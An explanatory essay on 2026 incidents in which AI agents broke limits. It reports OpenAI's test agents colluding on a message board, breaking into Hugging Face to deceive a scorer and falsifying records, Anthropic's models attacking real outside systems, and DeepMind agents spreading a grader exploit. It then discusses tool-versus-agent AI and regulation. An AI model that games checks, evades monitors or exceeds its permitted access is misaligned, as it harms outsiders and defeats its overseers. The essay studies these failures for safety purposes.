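Nobody at OpenAI asked an agent to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives the agent a flaw in a piece of software to use to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The instructions made clear that the agent should use only that flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had left off many of the safeguards in its public products because it wanted to find out what the models could do.

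Many of the tasks probably had no solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30–40% of them the named vulnerability does not lead to the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another safety group. OpenAI gave them access to its records on its own premises for six days. Together with OpenAI's report, their account gives this sequence:

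| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | Agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out a server that agents used to install software | OpenAI closed a known security hole, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| 8–9 July | Agents set up a new message board and regained internet access | OpenAI did not notice |
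| 10–13 July | Agents found Hugging Face login details exposed online, then broke into its servers | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
| 13–19 July | Agents took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers | An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two intrusions, told Hugging Face and went public |

The new message board began with one agent's request for help. The agent had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed traces of other agents on the shared server. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. They divided up the work, and a few assigned tasks to the rest. Some agreed to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others.

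Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive this scorer, and broke into Hugging Face partly because its servers might hold information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so an agent could have handed in its flag on the first day and passed without breaking into Hugging Face.

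The evidence about the agents' motives comes from their chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it acts. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned the scorer, 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping the other agents. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions for about 30. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, calling it a primary driver of the incident. The sorting was rough and the two motives overlap, but on either account the agents were trying to get a passing score.

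Many of these agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought this would manipulate a real person. Still, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The investigators found no agent that alerted a human, and at most six that considered it.

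OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI system ran the intrusion from start to finish and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI was unaware that its agents were attacking anyone, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

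Much remains uncertain. OpenAI chose which dates the outside investigators could examine, and their brief did not include how the behaviour arose in training. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they had were far too long for a person to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. Some agents had also learnt to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all the falsifications the investigators found were small trials. OpenAI had also trained its agents to cooperate in some settings, so they may have treated messages from other agents as legitimate instructions.

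None of this casts much doubt on step 2, because no person chose Hugging Face as a target and the instructions ruled out the route the agents took. The incident also shows how an AI agent differs from the Morris worm, which had four fixed ways into a computer. When OpenAI rebuilt its server in early July, it erased an earlier message board and closed one way of gaining control of the server. Within about a day of the restart, newly launched agents had found other ways to communicate and to reach the internet.

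### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

All four cases happened in hacking exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude's task in each was to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a flag. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The instructions also did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

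| Model | What it did to outsiders | How its reasoning described them | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | As part of a simulated internet | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | As part of a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
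| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded users' data from a company with nearly the same name as its target, and deleted an account | As real, but included in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outside machine and read one person's private information | As part of the exercise | It used up its budget |

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures because Claude kept writing that the targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, in an assessment that found two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even when this could do harm.

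The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of these outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such signs in only 1% of its steps. So the model could recognise the evidence, but rarely did so during the task.

Anthropic then tested whether Mythos 5 would have acted differently if it had read the situation correctly. It replayed the incident from just before the model committed to publishing the package, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at roughly 45%. The model always abandoned its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that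 the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated one.

Reminders worked only briefly. When Anthropic inserted a message telling the model to keep to the systems named in its task, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the message came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the message. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity makes it more likely to continue, and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

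Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed, without checking, that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. In replays, further proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero. The claim that "the models thought it was a simulation" is therefore true of only two of the four.

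The other two models were more hesitant, but neither was reliably safe. The research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point, so its restraint may have been luck. When Anthropic gave it an explicit way to give up without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and then tried to end the task on its own initiative. It tried seven more times later, but the command did not work because of another configuration error.

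These cases support step 2 less strongly than the attack on Hugging Face does. Anthropic had told Claude to attack something and had not told it where to stop, so the harm was closer to what people had asked for. The designers of the exercise may even have intended the solution to be publishing a malicious package inside the simulation. But nobody had picked the 15 systems that installed the package or the company whose users lost their data. Nobody had suggested that Mythos 5 look for cryptocurrency, either. It did so to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an account.

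Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found weak signs that Mythos 5's stated confidence did not match its internal state. It calls these results inconclusive, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. It found no sign that any of the four models had worked with other agents, tried to hide what it was doing or pursued a goal beyond its task. Anthropic has arranged for METR to investigate all four incidents independently.

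### Other companies, and how cheating spreads

Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. The problem is therefore not limited to one company's training or one badly built test.

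Unlike Anthropic's incidents, the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents that influenced one another. According to OpenAI, one agent stopped because it recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

Google DeepMind saw cheating spread among its AI agents in a more contained setting. Import AI (2026) reports that 100 DeepMind agents were working together on 71 open mathematics problems and had correctly solved 37 in about an hour. Then one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the method spread through the group's shared library, and the agents used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant to use it at first but did so as others moved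 ahead.

Anecdotes like these cannot show how strong the influence is. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. So the board might have gathered agents already inclined to cheat and given them an excuse.

Even so, what other agents wrote influenced some of them, including the one that obeyed the "GO". OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by others, and it is building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. An agent's propensity to do harm can therefore depend on the agents it works with as well as on the model. A company that tests its agents one at a time could get reassuring results and then find that the agents behave quite differently in teams.

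### The tool view of these incidents

Defenders of the tool view think people caused these incidents. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, calls the experiments a reckless use of an ordinary technology. The journalist Eoin Higgins says the companies had not properly restricted the agents. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that OpenAI's incident was more about failed containment than about an attacker, and that long-established security practices still decide how such cases turn out. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes Anthropic's incidents to a misconfiguration, not to a model deciding to break out.

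The companies' own reports strongly support this reading. In late May, OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the server failure in July did not understand how much this mattered. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* quotes the company's admission of a "failure of operational security".

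Newport and Higgins are right that people were careless, but the harm could have required both that carelessness and the agents' choices. One way to test this is to change the model while keeping the people's arrangements the same, then keep the model and change the arrangements.

Anthropic simulated a badly configured hacking exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's public models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards attacked in 38% of runs. The same carelessness therefore leads to very different amounts of harm depending on the model.

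The same model can be far less dangerous when people set it up differently. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In that test, the rate of compromise could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get.

Neither side can therefore explain the incidents alone. A defender of the tool view could answer that people also trained the models, so the differences between models also result from human choices. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 supports this. The company trained one version with extra exercises that taught the model to accept failure and one without. It released the one without, partly because staff found it much more usable, and now considers this a mistake. But Anthropic did not know at the time how the model would behave, and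 its tests before release did not reveal anything this serious, so someone had to examine the model to find out.

Misconfiguration also does not explain every case. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

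### What tests show about ordinary use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from developers' tests, which differ from ordinary use in ways that make trouble more likely. The companies told the agents to hack something and switched off safeguards, and several of the tasks were impossible. Agents with unusually large budgets were also mainly responsible for the attack in the OpenAI case. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely unless someone has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

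The safeguards in public products would probably have helped too, though unevenly. Anthropic tested the filter that blocks dangerous actions in its coding agent, Claude Code, on its incidents. The filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. A separate system that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which led the reviewing model to treat it as simulated too. When Anthropic removed those statements, the system flagged about 50%.

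Some evidence suggests that this behaviour also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave its models simulated jobs in software engineering, data engineering and system administration that they could not finish without probing or breaking the boundaries of their environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross a boundary in 59% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Newer models seem to do this less, which suggests that training can reduce the problem. These figures measure what agents do once they are stuck, and nobody knows how often agents get stuck this way in ordinary use. It may not be rare. The payroll agent, for example, might find that its login cannot open a file it needs and that someone has left a manager's password in a shared folder.

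Simulations can mislead in either direction. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may behave worse because it concludes that nothing is at stake. In every run of Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise that involved severe harm, the model had correctly described its surroundings as at least partly fake. But models can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. Mythos 5 gave the same justification on the real internet, and Anthropic suspects that models trained largely in simulations may lean towards this conclusion whenever they are unsure. If so, an agent could make the same mistake in a customer's live accounts.

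## Whether a capable AI system can be kept as a tool

One way to prevent incidents like these would be to build AI that advises people but never acts. Holden Karnofsky made an early case for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was assessing the institute where Yudkowsky worked. The institute hoped to work out how to give an extremely capable AI agent goals that were safe for people. Karnofsky thought it had neglected a safer option, which he called tool AI.

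### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and traffic and then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent can make the same calculation of which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarises the result for a person, including the alternatives and their likely effects, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution, so he expected they could write a summary step instead.

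A tool AI of this kind would show the accountant with the payroll problem that a template keeps overwriting the overtime file, and list several ways to fix it. The accountant would then make the change. Some people objected to Karnofsky that a tool has to gather information, which is already a kind of action. He answered that it could work from a fixed set of data and recommend what else to collect. People could stop reviewing particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

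Yudkowsky replied the same year that most software is not like a route planner. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without asking their owners, because the answer would not be worth the interruption. He also thought the summary step hid much of the difficulty. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, perhaps nobody can check the claim by reading the sequence.

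The program therefore has to select what to tell the user, and its designers have to decide what counts as a good selection. If they score the program on how well the user's expectations match the outcome, a poor plan with a predictable result can outscore a better one that is hard to explain. If they score it only on the outcome, it may score highest by misleading the user. Yudkowsky argued that tool AI was not the obvious solution and that building it safely would take the same expertise as building a safe agent, though he did not claim it was a bad idea. His worry about what the program tells the user also applies to today's chatbots, because companies train them partly on which answers people prefer, and people sometimes prefer flattering answers.

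*Tools want to become agents* raises another problem. Suppose a tool AI must find the best plan that uses only its owner's resources. The AI itself may be the most effective of those resources, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. In the payroll case, "give me a login and I will fix it" could be honest advice. The accountant could refuse, but many accountants would agree.

### Why agents might replace tools

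The writer Gwern Branwen thinks that tool AI would lose out even if it worked. The argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People want results rather than advice, and waiting for a person to approve each action is slow and expensive.
2. A system that can choose actions learns better than one that cannot.
3. An agent can always restrict itself to giving advice, so the best agent is never worse than the best tool.
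4. So people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, and an arrangement in which everyone sticks to tools will not last.

The premise about waiting relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose an AI takes 50 minutes to correct a payroll program and the accountant takes 10 minutes to check it. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 15 minutes instead of 60, and the accountant's share rises from a sixth to two thirds. Skipping the check would have saved little before, but now it would make the job three times as fast. The temptation to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves, even if the check is as useful as ever.

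The temptation to remove human approval is stronger when delays matter more. In high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, faster competitors would always beat a firm that waited for approval. In 2012 faulty software cost one such firm, Knight Capital, more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and Gwern suggests that no competitor could have kept enough people in the process to prevent this and stayed profitable. An employer that runs its payroll once a month can easily wait ten minutes for approval. But keeping a person in the process does not guarantee safety, because people who rely on a system lose the skill to check it, as drivers do when they follow directions without looking at the road signs.

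The premise about learning is weaker because Gwern uses "action" very broadly. The word covers a model's choice of which part of an input to concentrate on, which examples to learn from, and how long to compute. It also covers medical trials that stop as soon as the answer is clear, which can need far fewer patients than trials of a fixed size. These examples show that being able to choose helps a system learn. But most of these choices happen inside a computer, so Karnofsky's tool could make them too. A program can pick its own training examples, for instance, without access to outside systems such as email. The premise is stronger in experimental science, where a tool would have to wait for a person to run each experiment.

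Large language models provide evidence on both sides. They learnt most of what they know by predicting a fixed collection of text, without being able to act on anything, which the premise would not lead us to expect. But much of that text records people pursuing goals, and Gwern later noted how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate an agent after this training alone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that engineers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one, because training an AI to be effective tends to make it more driven. The cheating that followed training by reward fits this claim, although later models cheated less after further training.

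The premise that an agent is never worse than a tool is almost true by definition if we compare the best score each could achieve. Gwern adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when not to act. An agent that has not learnt this can do more harm than a tool with the same knowledge. As a chatbot, Claude Mythos 5 might have recommended publishing a malicious software package, but it could not have published one. A buyer may also reasonably accept lower average performance in return for a milder worst case, much as people pay for insurance.

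Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. His conclusion is therefore about what people will be tempted to do. Karnofsky had already considered that people might build agents in a race for power. He argued that this was a reason for security measures to stop them, since anyone reckless enough to build one would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals.

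### What developers connect to agents

If Gwern is right about demand, we would expect developers to increasingly give AI the means to act. The best evidence so far comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which examined 177,436 functions that agents can call. Developers also refer to these functions as "tools", but not in Karnofsky's sense. Most of the functions follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. A developer publishes a small program called an MCP server, which offers one or more functions, such as "search for tickets" or "send an email".

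Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected servers from GitHub, where programmers share code, and from a registry called Smithery. Filtering reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 genuine servers. A language model then sorted their functions into three groups: those that only read data, those that help an agent plan or analyse, and those that change something outside the agent. As a check, fourteen experts each labelled 100 functions and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein could get monthly download figures for 3,854 of the servers.

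| Share of monthly downloads | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that change something | 27% | 65% |
| The same, for functions published by registered companies | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose functions, such as control of a web browser | 41% | 50% |

Functions that change something made up only 36% of those published, so developers downloaded them disproportionately often. Total monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, and the number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 over the same period. Software development accounted for 90% of server downloads, and most of the functions that change something supported work with moderate stakes, such as editing files.

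These figures are better evidence of the direction of change than of its size. A download shows that someone installed a server, but it doesn't show that an agent ever called it, and Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The method also counts each installation as one use of every function on the server, so a server with 30 functions counts thirty times as much as an equally popular server with one. The method misses private software and the ready-made connections that companies build into their chatbots.

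The trend still supports Gwern's view that people want AI to act, but it does not show that they want it to act unsupervised. Stein cites a survey of practitioners in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically allowing at most ten steps before a person intervened. These practitioners chose agents over the tool Karnofsky proposed, but they kept some of the human control he wanted.

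### Turning a tool back into an agent

Karnofsky observes that programmers can separate calculation from execution, but users can also put the two back together. Anyone who can send questions to a capable tool AI can add the execution step by running it in a loop, with the same kind of scaffolding that turns a chatbot into a coding agent. Writing this software takes a tiny fraction of the effort needed to train a model. A company that runs the tool on its own servers can look for such loops and close the accounts running them, but it can't stop people who have downloaded the model. *llms as a planning overhang* describes language models as an accelerant for agents, because whoever builds an agent can use all the planning ability the tools already have. It also considers whether researchers should hurry to build agents before the tools get much better, a gamble that would bring agents sooner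 but make them weaker at first.

People who want to keep AI as a tool can try to remove its agency, limit what it can access, or shape what it tends to do. These approaches differ in how well they still work when a user runs the system in a loop.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, would keep AI a tool mainly by limiting what each system can do. In the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a defined job and limited resources, rather than one agent with broad goals. Together, the services could do almost anything, including develop new services. For the payroll problem, one service might find the fault, another write a correction and a third test it on a copy of the data. The accountant would then install the correction, so no single service would both handle the whole job and have the login.

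Drexler does not dismiss the danger of agents. A passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* describes the importance of such concerns as "assumed, not debated". The post itself warns that the methods used to build well-behaved systems can also be used to build badly behaved agents. It does not treat this as a reason to abandon Drexler's approach, because every approach has the same problem.

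A user could have a general-purpose model call the services in a loop, deciding each time which one to use next, and that model would then be an agent. Stein's data suggest that many people want such an agent. About 86% of published functions are narrow, like Drexler's services, but general-purpose ones made up half of downloads by February 2026. An agent that controls a browser can use any website where its owner is logged in, so nobody needs to build it a separate service for each task.

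### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international safety reports, and twelve co-authors propose a "Scientist AI". They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act. The Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have as little goal-directedness and ability to act as possible. It would explain observations and estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

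The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, with a probability for each. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer) = sum over all theories of P(answer if the theory is true) × P(theory given the data)

Suppose that the system has two theories about the payroll fault. It gives a 60% probability to a rounding error and 40% to a template that overwrites the file. Correcting the rounding would solve the problem with probability 0.95 under the rounding theory and 0.05 under the template theory. The chance that this correction works is

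(0.95 × 0.6) + (0.05 × 0.4) = 0.59

A system that adopted the theory it rated most likely would report 95%, which is far too confident. The design also handles text differently from an ordinary language model, which learns to continue what people have written. A Scientist AI would treat a sentence on a website as evidence that somebody wrote it, and separately estimate how likely it is to be true.

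Under Kenton and colleagues' causal test, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A Scientist AI should not count as an agent under this test, because its estimate should be 59% whatever the accountant intends to do with it. But a system scored on the accuracy of predictions that people read could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions, such as forecasting a bank run. Designers can reduce this danger by asking the system to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

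The loop is a more serious problem. Someone could ask the Scientist AI for each possible correction's chance of success and have a program carry out whichever scores highest. The rounding correction scores 59% and the template correction, with the same figures reversed, scores 41%, so the program tries the rounding first. If that fails, the failure raises the probability of the template theory from 40% to about 93%. The template correction now scores about 88%, so the program makes it. No part of the Scientist AI had a goal, yet the combined system arrived at the template correction on its own, as the coding agent did.

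This agent would still be safer than some others, because it would have the goal its user typed in and, if the design worked, no hidden goal from its training. But a thief could type in a harmful goal, and a careless user could leave out something important. A system that always takes the action most likely to succeed would also have the usual reasons to acquire access and avoid interruption.

Bengio and his co-authors therefore also propose using a Scientist AI to guard against agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, the system would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder that has a 98% chance of being a duplicate and a 2% chance of being the only copy. A company that tolerated a 5% risk of harm would let it go ahead. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an earlier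 paper Bengio worked on, explored a more cautious rule that relies on whichever plausible theory predicts the most harm. This rule would block the deletion, but it would also block many harmless actions. Such a guard limits what an agent can do, but only if someone has routed the agent's actions through it.

The 2025 paper described a research plan rather than a working system. That June, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea, with about $30 million in initial funding. A Scientist AI could contribute to research without acting, for example by suggesting which experiment would best distinguish between two theories. Gwern's first premise is still a problem for it in jobs where people mainly want something done.

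### Avoiding one combination of abilities

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, would allow much more. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once. He wants governments to prevent such systems for now, partly by limiting computing power, and to let developers continue with AI that lacks at least one of the three properties. His proposal would allow a self-driving car that is autonomous and good at driving, because it can do little else. It would also allow a program that predicts protein structures better than any scientist, because that is its only task, and a general, knowledgeable chatbot, as long as a person decides what to do with its answers.

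Aguirre's proposal removes autonomy only from systems that have both of the other properties, which spares many useful products from rules they do not need. But autonomy is easier to add than the other two. A user can turn a capable chatbot into a coding agent in an afternoon by writing a program that runs it in a loop. A route planner run in a loop only plans routes repeatedly, and making it general would take a different model. A lack of ability is therefore a much more reliable safeguard than a lack of autonomy, and a chatbot that counts as safe under Aguirre's scheme may gain the combination he wants to prevent once a user writes such a program.

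Companies have also moved towards this combination since he wrote. Coding agents already have all three properties to some degree, and personal agents such as Muse and Dots have brought them to millions of people. Whether these agents fall inside Aguirre's forbidden area depends on what counts as "highly". If the threshold is low, companies would have to withdraw popular products, but if it is high, agents like those that attacked Hugging Face would be allowed.

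### Training a model to fail rather than break the rules

Microsoft aims to build capable models that defer to people. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, promised in November 2025 that its "humanist superintelligence" would not have "high degrees of autonomy", as Roth (2025) reported in *Microsoft AI says it’ll make superintelligent AI that won’t be terrible*. On 14 September 2026 the company published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models, which Gibson (2026) describes in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*. The 37-page draft should guide model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

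Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways that people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", September 2026), so a model that can finish a task only by working around the rules has to fail instead.

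The code therefore shapes a model's propensity without changing its abilities, and whoever deploys the model would have to limit its access. The code's rule about failure addresses the problem in the tests of summer 2026, when agents given impossible tasks kept looking for a way to pass. A payroll agent that followed the code and found the manager's password in the shared folder would not use it, and would report that it could not open the file.

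Training a model to follow this rule is harder than writing it down. If the software that grades a model's work misses a violation, training rewards the violation, and the model may learn to hide what it does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to deceive a scorer. But the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's simulated jobs suggests that training can make a large difference.

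A user who adds a loop to a model supplies the missing execution step but leaves the model's disposition in place, so an agent built on an obedient model should still accept shutdown. But the disposition may weaken over a long run, as the effect of Anthropic's reminders to Mythos 5 did. Those reminders were instructions inserted during a run rather than training, so their weakening is only a reason to test Microsoft's models on long tasks as well as short ones.

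The code also applies only to Microsoft. A customer whose agent keeps reporting failure can switch to one that finishes the job, and Gwern would expect many to do so. Anthropic made a similar choice when it released the more usable version of Mythos 5 instead of the one with extra training in accepting failure.

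## Whether rules should apply to uses or to models

A law that bound every company would remove the disadvantage Microsoft accepts when it trains a model to fail rather than break the rules. Lawmakers would have to decide what triggers the law's duties. A use-based rule applies when someone uses AI for a particular purpose, such as hiring or medicine. A model-based rule applies because of a property of the model, such as its capabilities or the amount of computation used to train it. Steps 4 and 5 of the argument bear on this choice because, if nobody can list a general-purpose model's uses in advance, a legislature will struggle to write a rule for each use and may need rules for the model as well.

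### The case for regulating uses

The computer scientist Andrew Ng defends use-based rules by comparing AI models with electric motors. His late-2023 *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* describes a motor as a technology and a blender as an application. His 2024 letter *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad* adds that the same motor could go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. That might prevent some guided bombs, but people would also lose blenders and dialysis machines. Ng would rather have regulators examine each application and ban a few, such as certain munitions.

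Ng was opposing a California bill, SB 1047, which he feared could make developers liable if someone used their models to cause, for example, $500 million in damage. The final version, which the governor vetoed, was narrower. As Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, it would have made developers liable for disasters that resulted from their own failure to take reasonable care. Many manufacturers already have a similar duty.

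In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argues for regulating high-risk uses of AI, in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, instead of holding developers liable for harm done with their models. He compares a model's creator to the developer of a web browser or a calculator, who cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm. If the law held such developers liable, he argues, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make general-purpose tools.

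Matt Perault makes a similar case for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in lighter rules on development. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), he points out that American lawmakers held people accountable for what they did with the technical protocols behind websites and email, rather than putting burdens on the protocols themselves. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not dictate how companies make hammers. Laws against fraud and civil rights violations already apply to people who use AI, so Perault would train prosecutors to enforce them. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, also prefers by default to govern AI applications through each industry's existing laws.

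An advantage of existing laws is that courts and inspectors know how to apply them. But the hammer is an easy case, because almost all of its danger comes from the person holding it. When more of the danger comes from a thing's design, governments do restrict how people make it. The Mine Ban Treaty, for example, prohibits anti-personnel mines even for armies that would use them responsibly.

### How far a model resembles a motor

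The motor comparison works better for a chatbot than for an agent, and it isn't perfect for either.

| Feature of an electric motor | Model that only answers | Model that chooses and carries out steps |
|---|---|---|
| It has more uses than its maker can list | True | True |
| Its maker cannot watch what buyers do with it | True only if users run their own copies | True only if users run their own copies |
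| Buyers need their own expertise to build something dangerous with it | Partly true, since the model may supply some expertise | Less true, since the model may also do some of the work |
| It does only what the machine around it makes it do | True, since it can only return an answer | False |

Unlike a motor, a chatbot might teach someone who could not build a weapon some of what they need to know. Ng answers that advice is not enough. ChatGPT can suggest finding a good coach and training hard, but winning an Olympic medal is still very difficult, and so is the laboratory work needed for a biological weapon. This reply is good for biological weapons but weaker for hacking, because an agent can write and run the code itself.

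Ng also compares the size of a model to the horsepower of a motor. He concedes that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but notes that either could help steer a nuclear weapon, so he thinks it makes sense to regulate weapons and not motors. In a nuclear weapon, though, the warhead does the damage, and a stronger steering motor would not make the explosion bigger. A model used to look for flaws in a hospital's software may be more like the warhead than the motor, because its ability can determine whether the attack works at all.

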